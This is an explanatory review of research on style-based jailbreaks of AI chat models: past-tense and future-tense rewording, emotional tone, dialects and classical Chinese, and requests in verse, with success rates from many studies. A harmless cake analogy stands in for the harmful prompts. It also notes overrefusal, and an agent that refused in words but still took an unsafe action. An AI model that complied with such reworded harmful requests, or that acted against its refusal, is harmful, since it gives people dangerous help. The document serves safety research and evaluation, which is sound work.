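# Jailbreaks that change the style of a request rather than its subject

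## Refusal training and two ways to vary a harmful request

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI chat model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks rely on ciphers or long strings of machine-generated characters. A style-based jailbreak instead keeps the harmful goal of a request but changes its tense, tone, genre or register, for example by turning a command into a question about the past or a few lines of verse. Writing one takes no technical skill. The success of these jailbreaks raises the question of how much a model's refusals depend on the wording of a request and how much on what the user wants.

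Large language models first learn to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. A pretrained model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, some of it dangerous, and does not consistently withhold any of it. Refusal training then teaches the model to withhold dangerous information.

### How a model learns to refuse

As a harmless example, suppose a developer wants a model to refuse requests for cake recipes. The developer usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which means collecting sample requests, pairing each with the reply the model should give, and adjusting the model until it produces such replies by itself. Most pairs show ordinary help, but a small share show a forbidden request ("Give me a recipe for a sponge cake") with a refusal. In the training data that *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes, the refusal consists of a statement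 such as "That's not something I can provide guidance on" and a rationale that explains why.

The next stage is preference training. The developer collects a better and a worse reply to the same request, and training makes the better one more likely. Direct preference optimization uses only these pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For a cake request, the refusal is the preferred reply.

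The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, released its intermediate versions, so outsiders can measure how each training stage affects refusal. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve of these versions on 440 unsafe requests from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024). The pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. In the ordinary chat version, supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the improvement, cutting the rate to 3.0%. Preference optimization then raised it, and reinforcement learning brought it back down to 3.9%. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal on three models and found that the choice of method also changed how a model computes a refusal, even apart from the effect of the data.

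Safety training can also cause overrefusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one. For example, a model trained to refuse help with baking a cake might also refuse to discuss the history of the wedding cake or answer a question about a "cake of soap". *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) treats overrefusal as a second way for safety training to fail, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, includes a test made of benign prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. Developers therefore cannot solve the problem by training a model to refuse every request that mentions a word associated with the forbidden subject.

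### From a few wordings to all the others

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, point out that no training set can hold every rewording of every harmful request, so refusal has to generalize from a few examples per harm. They cite studies in which refusals learned in English carry over to other languages, but this transfer is incomplete. When Xie and colleagues translated their unsafe requests into Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi, the GPT-3.5, Llama-3 and Gemma models they tested complied 20 to 60 percentage points more often than with the English originals.

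The examples a model learns from are also less varied than the requests it will receive. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) examined the last sentence of each user prompt in the open training data behind three model families. Between 59% and 87% of those sentences were commands, depending on the family and the training stage. These figures cover all prompts, not just harmful ones.

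They then tested the effect of such training data. Starting from a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they fine-tuned one copy with no safety examples and another with a small number, all phrased as commands. They put 100 harmful requests to each copy in eight grammatical forms, trying each request ten times in each form, and counted an attack as successful if any of the ten tries drew a harmful answer. For commands, the safety examples cut the success rate from 38% to 0%. This training barely carried over to conditionals (the cake version would be "If someone wanted to bake a sponge cake, what would they do?"), where the rate fell only from 90% to 85%. Past-tense questions fell in between, from 86% to 58%. The experiment shows the problem clearly, but it was a small training run on one small model, and commercial developers use far more data.

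### The terms of measurement

A direct request is a harmful request that the user states without disguise. Testers sort harmful requests by subject into hazard categories. AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, has twelve, including privacy, hate and indiscriminate weapons.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attempt in a way that most later work follows in substance. The attacker takes a prompt P that the model has learned to refuse and submits a modified prompt P′, hoping for an on-topic answer to P. An answer can suit P′ without answering P, and the paper does not count this as a success. In its example, the original question is about a bomb and the model explains how to make a bath bomb.

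Tests produce thousands of answers, so researchers mostly use a judge model, a language model that reads each answer and marks it safe or unsafe. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function of the answer and the original prompt P, so the notation reflects the bath-bomb point. Xie and colleagues tell their judge to label answers by their substance, so a recipe after three sentences of apology still counts as a recipe, and a cheerful "Sure!" with no recipe counts as a refusal. Judges make mistakes, sometimes many. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, checked their judge against human labels and found that it labelled 16.4% of the unsafe answers safe and 37.9% of the safe ones unsafe.

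The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = (number of answers labelled unsafe) ÷ (number of all answers evaluated)

If a tester sends 200 disguised cake requests and the judge finds a usable recipe in 30 of the replies, the ASR is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. When the tester allows several tries per goal, as Klerings and colleagues did, the ASR is the share of goals for which at least one try worked. This figure is never lower than the average rate for single tries and is often much higher. Maple and colleagues also advise comparing any ASR with the unsafe rate for direct requests, because a model that gives out the recipe when asked directly has not been jailbroken.

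### Changing what the user asks for, or how

A tester can probe the cake rule by changing the subject, asking for something else the developer has forbidden, or by changing the form, asking for the same thing differently. Maple and colleagues call hazards and attacks "complementary and orthogonal", meaning that a tester can combine any harmful subject with any way of asking. *SORRY-Bench* varies both. Its 440 base requests, all phrased as commands, cover 44 unsafe topics with ten requests each. Xie and colleagues rewrote each request in 20 ways, which added 8,800 more.

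Suppose the imaginary developer also forbids pie recipes, so cakes and pies are two hazard categories. The table shows the sponge-cake request and five variations on it.

| Version | Wording | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | "Give me a recipe for a sponge cake." | Nothing yet | |
| Different food | "Give me a recipe for an apple pie." | The goal | The plain command |
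| Past tense | "How did people bake sponge cakes in the 1950s?" | The tense, and a command becomes a question | The dish |
| Verse | "Butter and sugar, flour and egg, / cold in the bowl when the morning is new: / tell me the steps by which they become / the sponge on the table at quarter past two." | The genre and the vocabulary | The dish and the wish for steps |
| Story | "In this story a baker teaches her daughter to make a sponge cake. Explain what the daughter does at each step." | The task, which is now to interpret a text | The dish, and the method if the answer supplies it |
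| Persona | "You are Odile, a pastry chef in a town with no rules about cake. How do you make your sponge?" | The part the model plays and the rules that seem to hold | The dish and a fairly plain question |

The apple pie request is a content-category attack, which varies the harmful subject and keeps the plain form of asking. It can show that the developer trained the model well on cakes and badly on pies, but not whether the model still follows the cake rule when a request is reworded. The past-tense question and the verse are style-based jailbreaks in the strict sense, if they work. Verse can have a large effect. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of about 43% for harmful requests that a model had turned into poems. The story is an interpretive-task attack,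 since it hides the goal in a text and asks for an analysis. The Odile request is a role-play attack. Like persuasion, role-play adds a reason or a licence to comply, which a change of style alone does not.

The sponge-cake command and its verse version form a matched pair because they have the same goal and differ only in form. If the model refuses the command but answers the poem, the form is probably the reason. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a failure of invariance, in which the model's behaviour changes with the surface form of a request even though the intent stays the same.

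### Why "same goal" is hard to guarantee

That reasoning holds only if the goal stays fixed, and rewriting a request tends to shift it. For example, a good reply to the past-tense question in the table might describe post-war rationing and unreliable ovens without ever giving a quantity of flour. A user who wanted a recipe would not get one, and the model may have done nothing wrong by answering the historical question.

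A paraphrase can preserve the content of a request to different degrees. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of overrefusal, uses a three-step scale for paraphrases that works just as well here. At the first step, the paraphrase keeps every entity, event and action in the original. At the second it may drop one, and at the third it may drop any number. "Please could I have a recipe for a sponge cake?" is at the first step. The question about the 1950s is at the second because it drops the recipe. It is hard to keep a verse paraphrase at the first step because metaphor replaces one thing with another, and Bisconti and colleagues accept that writing in verse changes the meaning somewhat.

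Researchers have guarded against drift in several ways, none of them complete. Klerings and colleagues manually reviewed samples of their rewrites. Maple and colleagues replaced invalid or incomplete rewrites. Bisconti and colleagues told the model that wrote their poems to preserve the original task, then checked that each poem still belonged to its hazard category, and discarded fewer than 1%. This check would catch a poem whose subject had changed from cake to pie, but it would miss one whose request had changed from a cake recipe to an explanation of why sponges rise.

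Scoring the answer against the original prompt helps, but the judge must be strict. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested past-tense questions on o1-mini and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024 that reason before they answer. The judges reported high success rates, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that some gave general information on how to write a certain kind of article, although the original request was for the article itself. Part of a measured style effect can therefore come from rewording that makes the request less harmful, so that the model gives a less harmful answer.

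### Two explanations from 2023

The vocabulary that researchers still use to explain jailbreaks comes from Wei and colleagues, who proposed two ways for safety training to fail.

They called one "mismatched generalization." Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns to handle some kinds of text in which it never learned to refuse. The cake model has read thousands of poems and can work out the request in the table's verse. If all its refusal examples were plain commands, nothing in its training connects the poem with the rule. Wei and colleagues' clearest example was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. On 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of the direct versions and 34% of the encoded ones. Its greater ability made it more vulnerable to the encoded requests than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which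 stayed at 3%, mostly because it could not read the code.

The other failure is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Odile's prompt does this mildly, by instructing the model to stay in character when refusing would mean breaking character. To test the idea, Wei and colleagues made GPT-4 begin its reply with a set phrase. It gave harmful answers to 22% of the 32 requests (seven) when the phrase was eager and 6% (two) when it was a neutral "Hello!" These counts are small, and Claude v1.3, the other main model they tested, gave no harmful answers in either condition, so the comparison supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it is general.

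One of their thirty methods, called "poems", asked the model to write several poems and to answer the harmful request in prose alongside them. The request itself was not in verse, so the 12% success rate on both models is little evidence of how well requests in verse work.

Wei and colleagues proposed the two failure modes as hypotheses and noted that they could confirm them only indirectly because the leading models were closed. The idea's status has changed little since then. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis about something researchers still understand poorly, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) bases its experiments on it. The two modes can also occur together. For example, a recipe request placed in a story about a baker appears in an unusual context and comes with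 an instruction to be a helpful reader.

The two explanations call for different fixes. Adding refusal examples in a new grammatical form should help if the original examples never covered that form, but it would not remove a conflict between two training aims. Klerings and colleagues tested this with a third copy of their Llama model, trained on safety examples in a mixture of grammatical forms. The attack success rate fell from 85% to 8% on conditionals and from 58% to 10% on past-tense questions, as expected under mismatched generalization. It rose from 0% to 23% on plain commands, probably in part because the mixture included fewer refusal examples in that form.

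## Changes of tense, tone and dialect

Putting a request in the past tense is one of the smallest changes of form that researchers have tested, and in 2024 it often got harmful answers out of leading commercial models. Two years later, Klerings and colleagues' small Llama model, which had learned to refuse from examples phrased as commands, still answered many past-tense questions. The commercial models had the same weakness even though their developers train them on far more refusals.

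### The past tense in 2024

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten kinds of harm. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to reword each request up to 20 times as a question about the past, like the one about sponge cakes in the 1950s. They counted a success if any rewording drew an unsafe answer.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate on OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%. On Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet it rose from 0% to 53%. Llama-3 8B had the lowest rate, 27%, but it was helped by a system prompt (standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message) that instructed it to avoid harmful content.

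Allowing twenty tries inflates these success rates, but a single past-tense rewording already worked for 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. The rates also depended on the judge. They were 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Llama-3 70B, a stricter judge, and 73% and 61% with a simple rule-based judge. Under all three judges, the rates were much higher than for direct requests.

The researchers also compared the past tense with a more technical attack that was already well known, in which a program adds a string of characters optimized against another model. According to the Llama judge, both methods succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On OpenAI's newer GPT-4o, the strings succeeded on 1% of requests and the past tense on 65%.

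These rewordings changed more than tense. They also turned commands into questions and replaced the user with unnamed people in the past. Any of these changes could make a request look like curiosity about history, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The method worked less well on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event, than on requests for general knowledge. That makes sense, because a question about the past is an awkward way to request a piece of writing.

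### Why the future tense worked less well

Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment with questions about the future to test whether the past tense itself mattered. These questions succeeded more often than direct requests, but less often than past-tense questions on every model. The success rate fell from 88% with the past tense to 61% with the future tense on GPT-4o, from 74% to 25% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 53% to 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

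"Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" suggests two explanations for why past-tense requests get past refusals more often than future-tense ones, but tests neither. The refusal examples in the training data may include more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, giving models more practice at refusing them. Alternatively, models may treat questions about the future as more dangerous than questions about history, regardless of the mix of refusal examples.

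Klerings and colleagues' experiment gives the training-data explanation some support. Their command-trained model complied with conditionals even more often than with past-tense questions. A model that tended to refuse hypotheticals in general should have complied with conditionals less often. The support is weak, though, because conditionals and questions about the future are different forms.

In successful attacks on the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview, however, the summary of the model's reasoning often described the request as potentially harmful, but the model answered because the question was historical. OpenAI had trained both models' reasoning on its usage policies. The GPT-4 judge scored past-tense questions as successful on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview. The Llama judge's figure was 50% for both models, and some of the supposed successes contained only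 general information.

OpenAI also screened requests to the o1 models with a separate input filter. It blocked 78% of the present-tense requests on average and only 27% of the past-tense ones. The researchers had not tried to get around the filter, so whatever led the chat models to treat past-tense questions as harmless apparently affected the filter too.

### Tense in newer models

The pattern persisted a year and a half later. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on 60 harmful requests based on threats in Nigeria, including local fraud schemes, exam cheating and election interference. They wrote each request in English and Hausa, a major West African language, using four time frames, and tested each version once on each model. Across both languages, the models gave unsafe answers to 60.0% of present-tense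 requests, 84.4% of past-tense requests, 42.8% of future-tense requests and 71.9% of convoluted questions that mixed past and future.

The table compares their English results with those from 2024, as the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe answer. The figures for the older models come from the GPT-4 judge.

| Study | Model | Direct or present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, up to 20 rewordings | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
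| | GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| | o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |
| Said and Sani, one version of each request | GPT-5.1 | 38 | 83 | 37 |
| | Claude 4.5 Opus | 60 | 85 | 43 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 92 | 58 |

The newer models gave unsafe answers to a far higher share of direct requests, probably because the two studies used different requests more than because of any decline in safety. Many chatbots will discuss exam cheating when a user asks outright. The high starting rates also limit how much a jailbreak can add. Gemini 3 Pro answered 73% of the plain requests and 92% of the past-tense versions, so the change of tense made no difference for most of them. The GPT-5.1 result is more informative, because the number of English requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 23 of the 60 to 50 when the only deliberate change was to the past tense.

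Some of that rise may reflect a change in what is being asked. A newspaper might explain how students cheated five years ago, and a judge with a strict rubric could still mark that answer unsafe. Said and Sani checked their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, against human labels on 270 answers. The two agreed on 86.7%, and the judge missed harm more often than it marked harmless answers unsafe. The most common kind of unsafe answer presented usable detail as history.

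In 2024, future-tense questions drew more unsafe answers than direct requests, but in 2025 they drew fewer than present-tense questions. The number of tries may be enough to explain the difference, since a wording that usually fails can still succeed once in twenty tries. Answers about the future are also partly guesswork, which may make them less useful to an attacker and less likely to count as unsafe.

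The past tense also works better than the future tense for jailbreaking image generators. Mukhopadhyay (2026) found this in *PAST2HARM* on all three systems tested, two commercial and one open. The success rates in the paper's abstract don't match those in its results table, so the ordering is more reliable than the exact numbers.

For language models released in 2026, the evidence on changes of tense is indirect. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Anthropic's Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed transformations such as ciphers and stock role-play, none of which changed the tense, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. Rewordings that another model wrote for each request succeeded more often, reaching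 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1, but these used persuasion. The results show that Anthropic has largely closed off fixed, recognizable disguises, but not that a fluent question about the past would fail.

### Eleven tones of voice

A change of tone can, in principle, leave the request unchanged. An anxious user and an angry one can both ask for a sponge-cake recipe in the same words and express their feelings in the sentence before. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested eleven tones, from polite and flattering to scolding and threatening. They put 512 harmful requests from three public datasets to 16 models, most of them open models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters.

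They applied each tone in two ways. The first used a fixed template that put the same emotional wording around every unaltered request. In the second, the fitted version, GPT-4.1 rewrote each request in the required tone. The table gives the average success rate on each dataset, with each of the 16 models weighted equally.

| Dataset | Direct request | Fixed template | Fitted rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
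| MultiJail | 5% | 20% | 29% |
| JailbreakHub | 32% | 45% | 49% |
| HarmBench | 10% | 20% | 36% |

Llama 3.2 3B had the largest rise, from 7.0% on direct HarmBench requests to 64.5% on fitted rewrites. Size did not reliably protect a model. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 10.5% to 63.0% on the same requests, while Qwen2.5 72B rose only from 1.5% to 7.0%. The rate for Grok 4, one of the few commercial models in the test, roughly doubled on HarmBench and hardly changed on JailbreakHub.

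Fitted rewrites beat fixed templates on average in all three datasets, and by a wide margin on HarmBench. Panda and Rai suggest that the rewrites are harder to tell from innocent questions because they resemble natural conversation. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4.1 sometimes softened requests or changed their grammar when rephrasing them. Templates cannot do that, so the smaller rise they produced is better evidence for an effect of tone alone.

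On HarmBench, requests worded to sound curious, fearful or compassionate drew unsafe answers most often, at rates of 13.8%, 13.2% and 12.2%. Hostile wordings did so far less often, at 2.8% for threats, 2.7% for scolding and 2.3% for passive aggression.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the model averages. No single tone comes near 36%, which suggests that the averages count a request as a success if any of the eleven tones worked. Panda and Rai hint at this when they write that "at least one linguistic style" can get through, although their formula doesn't include this rule. If so, each request had eleven chances to succeed when styled but only one when direct. That still wouldn't explain why every tone scored below 13% on JailbreakHub while direct requests averaged 32%. The ranking of the tones is therefore easier to trust than the size of the reported increases.

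### Whether a fearful or compassionate tone is only style

The successful tones were partly persuasion, because they also gave the model a reason to answer. In the compassionate template, the user appeals to the model's kindness and reminds it that its purpose is to help people. In the fearful template, the user admits to being nervous and expresses trust in the model. A purer change of tone would add feeling without asking the model to respond to it.

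However, an appeal for help can't be the whole explanation. Pleading is the strongest appeal, since the user claims to have nobody else to turn to, but it scored only 4.7% on HarmBench, about the same as anger at 4.4%.

Grammar may account for some of the difference. Panda and Rai print one request in all eleven fitted versions. The versions in the four most successful tones on HarmBench (curious, fearful, compassionate and sad) all ask what could, might or would happen, while the angry and threatening versions make plain demands. Klerings and colleagues' model was also weak against such hypothetical phrasing. One example can't establish that the whole set follows this pattern, but it suggests that part of the effect credited to emotion comes from the conditional phrasing.

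*EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, which placed a first-person statement of distress before each request and changed nothing else. This had almost no effect on how two small models handled harmful requests. Qwen3-8B went from answering none of them to answering 0.52%, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed at zero. Both models refused harmless requests more often, with refusals rising from 5.73% to 22.92% in Qwen3-8B and from 18.23% to 21.35% in Llama. In an example from the paper, the model comforts the user without answering the question.

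Tone may matter more when a model can take actions rather than only write text. In *Same Intent, Different Actions*, Kim (2026) gave three Qwen3 models 52 harmful tasks in Korean, a language whose honorifics mark politeness and social rank. Each task came in six forms: neutral, polite, indirect, urgent, backed by authority, and with the user offering to take responsibility. In the text-only setting, Kim detected no unsafe answers to any of the six forms, though the scoring relied on a list of phrases that signal compliance or refusal.

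When the three models could use simulated tools, such as one for transferring files, the urgent form caused the most safety violations in each. From the smallest model to the largest, the rates were 5.8%, 10.3% and 15.4%, compared with 0.0%, 1.9% and 5.1% for the neutral form. Sometimes a model refused in words but still carried out the unsafe action. The polite form did not have the same effect as the urgent one, and in the largest model it led to fewer violations than the neutral form.

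Like the compassionate wording, the original urgent wording changed more than tone, because it also told the model to skip procedural checks. Kim removed that instruction and compared the result with a neutral introduction of similar length. Every model still committed more violations with the urgent version, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The simulated environment also contained a label naming the form of each harmful request, so the models may have reacted to the label as well as the wording. The experiment is a reason to test tone on models with tools, but it doesn't show how much urgency matters.

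Speech can separate feeling from wording, since a speaker can sound frightened without changing a word. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) reports that some emotions in a speaker's voice drew substantially more harmful responses from audio models than others. Medium intensity often drew more than mild or strong emotion. Tone alone can therefore have some effect, at least on audio models. For text, most of the large increases in harmful responses come from wordings that also add an appeal or rephrase the request.

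### Dialect and classical Chinese

Putting a request into a dialect changes most of its words but should not change its goal. Earlier results with whole languages, such as Xie and colleagues' translations into Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi, gave reason to expect a large effect. By late 2025, results were less consistent. In Said and Sani's test, GPT-5.1 gave safe answers to 45.4% of the English requests and only 30.8% of the Hausa ones, but Claude 4.5 Opus was safer in Hausa, at 44.6% against 37.1% in English.

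Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Obscure but Effective* that prompts in classical Chinese, the literary language of premodern China, had success rates of nearly 100% on six models. The prompts differed from direct requests in more than their language, so the language may not fully explain the result. It may have contributed through mismatched generalization, if the models had read many old texts in pretraining but had seen few refusals in classical Chinese.

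Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, tested the method's components separately to see which mattered. The study used 50 harmful requests, two target models (GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-Reasoner) and three varieties of Chinese: Shanghainese and Cantonese, which are living regional varieties with millions of speakers, and classical Chinese.

Such an attack could succeed because of its language or dialect, its cultural framing (such as a setting in a local tea house), or what Xu calls a strategy bank. This is a menu of choices for building a prompt around a request. A program picks combinations from the menu and revises them according to the judge's scores. The table shows the range of success rates across the varieties of Chinese and the two models.

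| Version of the request | Strategy bank | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| English original | No | 0–2% |
| Plain Mandarin translation | No | 2–6% |
| Plain translation into a dialect or classical Chinese | No | 0–8% |
| Dialect or classical Chinese, cultural choices held fixed | Yes | 100% |
| Mandarin, cultural choices free to vary | Yes | 98–100% |
| Dialect or classical Chinese, all choices free to vary | Yes | 100% |
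| English, Mandarin or a general Chinese register, with no cultural content | Yes | 100% |

The strategy bank made the attacks work. Translation into a dialect added almost nothing by itself, and the highest figure, 8% for classical Chinese on DeepSeek-Reasoner, was only four requests out of 50. With a strategy bank, standard Mandarin and English worked about as well as any dialect.

The table makes the evidence on cultural framing look a little more direct than it is. When Xu held the cultural choices fixed, the program could no longer vary them, but they stayed in the prompt at a default setting. The last row is a better test, because there Xu replaced the cultural choices with neutral ones covering role, format, scenario and pretext. The success rate remained at 100%, so the cultural framing was unnecessary.

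Having a strategy bank also seems to have mattered more than searching through many combinations. With the neutral version, the program averaged only 1.24 to 1.54 queries per request, so its first prompt usually worked. Xu began a more direct test, which draws prompts from the bank without learning from earlier failures, but had finished it for only one of six planned combinations of language and model. All 33 requests succeeded in that combination.

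The classical Chinese prompts were made from roles, scenarios and pretexts, so they are mostly role-play and persuasion, whatever language they are in. Their near-perfect success rate is evidence that elaborate framing gets models to comply, but little evidence that models fail to recognize a harmful request in an old literary style. A plain translation into classical Chinese succeeded on one of the 50 requests to GPT-4o.

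Dialect could still make a difference that the experiment was unable to detect, because nearly every version with a strategy bank reached a 100% success rate, which left no room for a dialect to raise it. The number of queries did vary. In the full attack on GPT-4o, the program needed an average of 2.56 queries for classical Chinese, 3.54 for Shanghainese and 5.14 for Cantonese. All three versions needed more queries than the neutral strategy bank to reach the same result.

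The 100% figures also depend on a generous scoring rule. GPT-4o judged how fully each answer carried out the harmful request, on a scale up to 100. An answer could also gain a 20-point keyword bonus, and a total of 80 counted as success. In the full attack on GPT-4o, nearly all the successful answers scored exactly 80. Xu had a second judge, Qwen-Max, rescore 216 answers, half of them from versions without a strategy bank. With the bonus removed, GPT-4o counted only about 5% of the sample as successes and Qwen-Max about 45%. The two judges' severity scores had a correlation of 0.87, so they largely agreed on which answers were worse, but they differed on how many passed the stricter cutoff. With the bonus included, Qwen-Max put the success rate of the strategy-bank attacks at 88.8%, still far above anything that translation alone achieved.

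## Harmful requests written as verse

Verse changes more of a request than tense or dialect does. A poem has its own layout and rhythm, and it usually replaces plain words with images, so a harmful request can lose most of the vocabulary that would mark it as harmful. The main evidence on how models respond comes from a November 2025 study by Bisconti and colleagues at Icaro Lab, an Italian research group that includes engineers, linguists and philosophers. The study drew wide press coverage.

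The idea came from optimized strings of characters, an attack that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had compared with putting requests in the past tense. Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, told the German broadcaster DW (*AI language models duped by poems*, 2025) that such a string may surprise a model much as experimental poetry surprises a reader. The team wanted to know whether real poetry would have the same effect without the mathematics.

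The researchers tested 25 models from nine developers. The study had two parts, one with 20 poems that the researchers wrote and one with 1,200 that a model wrote. They sent each request as a single message and kept each developer's default safety settings. Three open-weight judge models, which anyone can download and run, labelled the answers safe or unsafe, and people labelled a sample of the answers to check the judges' labels.

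### Twenty poems written by hand

The 20 poems asked for help in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control (such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's reach). None of the writers was a specialist. "Maybe we were terrible poets," Pierucci told DW, adding that better ones might have reached 100%. The team withheld the poems for safety reasons, so outsiders can't judge how closely each one matches a plain request.

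Of the models' 500 answers to the poems, 310 (62%) were unsafe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to every poem, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave none. Twelve of the 25 models gave unsafe answers to more than 70% of the poems. Each model was tested on only 20 poems, so one answer changes its rate by five percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

### Twelve hundred poems written by a model

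In the larger part of the study, Bisconti and colleagues took 1,200 harmful prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate test and had one model turn each into verse using a standard instruction. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 8.08% for the original prose to 43.07% for the poems. The table shows the averages by developer.

| Developer | Prose (%) | Verse (%) | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
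| DeepSeek | 9.90 | 72.04 | 62 |
| Mistral AI | 21.89 | 70.65 | 49 |
| Google | 8.86 | 65.76 | 57 |
| Qwen | 6.32 | 62.20 | 56 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.05 | 52.20 | 46 |
| Meta | 8.32 | 46.51 | 38 |
| xAI | 11.88 | 34.99 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 1.76 | 8.71 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 2.11 | 5.24 | 3 |

A low rate of harmful answers in prose did not predict a low rate in verse. Moonshot's and Qwen's models refused plain requests more reliably than xAI's but did much worse on poems. OpenAI's average also combines very different results. Its three GPT-5 models all stayed below 7% in verse, while the open-weight gpt-oss-20b reached 23.26%.

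Of the 25 models, 24 gave more unsafe answers to requests in verse than to requests in prose, though for GPT-5 nano the difference was less than one percentage point. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer, 0.60% for verse against 2.27% for prose, so the paper's title is slightly too strong in calling poetry a "universal" jailbreak.

Several models that resisted the converted prompts often gave unsafe answers to the hand-written poems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 45% of the hand-written poems and 9.69% of the converted ones, and gpt-oss-120b for 50% and 8.94%. Pierucci explained the gap by saying that people still write better poetry than machines. If he is right, the 43% average understates what a patient human attacker could achieve. But the two sets also made different requests, with the hand-written one concentrating on technical subjects such as malware and weapons, and that difference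 could explain the gap just as easily.

Bisconti and colleagues also compared their result with MLCommons' jailbreak test, in which specialized rewrites raised the rate of unsafe responses from 20.11% to 39.93%. Verse raised the rate by 35 percentage points, compared with about 20 for the MLCommons rewrites. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because MLCommons used its own judges and criteria.

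### The "18 times" figure

The study's most quoted finding is that verse made unsafe answers up to 18 times more frequent. That figure comes from one model, Qwen3-Max, whose rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.93% to 55.44%. Across all 25 models, the average rate rose about fivefold.

A ratio like this depends heavily on the starting rate. Nine other models had a larger rise than Qwen3-Max in percentage points. DeepSeek's V3.1 chat model had the largest, with its rate of unsafe answers going from 8.81% to 76.71%, but its ratio was only about nine because it started higher. gpt-oss-120b, one of the more resistant models in the study, had the second-highest ratio, about 11, because it had answered fewer than 1% of the prose prompts unsafely. The rise in percentage points better shows how many more harmful answers a user could get.

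### Whether smaller models refuse more

Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models refused poems more often than larger ones from the same developer. They cite the GPT-5 family and say the Claude and Grok families show similar trends. The table lists unsafe-answer rates for every family with a clear size order, smallest model first. Where a developer does not publish sizes, the order follows its product range.

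| Models, smallest first | Hand-written poems (%) | Converted prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 | 0, 5, 10 | 1.5, 3.7, 6.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 | 10, 45, 35 | 0.6, 9.7, 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 75, 90, 100 | 64.8, 65.8, 66.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, Mistral Large | 80, 85 | 65.5, 69.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-Max | 70, 90 | 69.1, 55.4 |
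| Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4 | 45, 35 | 35.6, 34.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick | 70, 70 | 49.6, 43.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | 65, 50 | 23.3, 8.9 |

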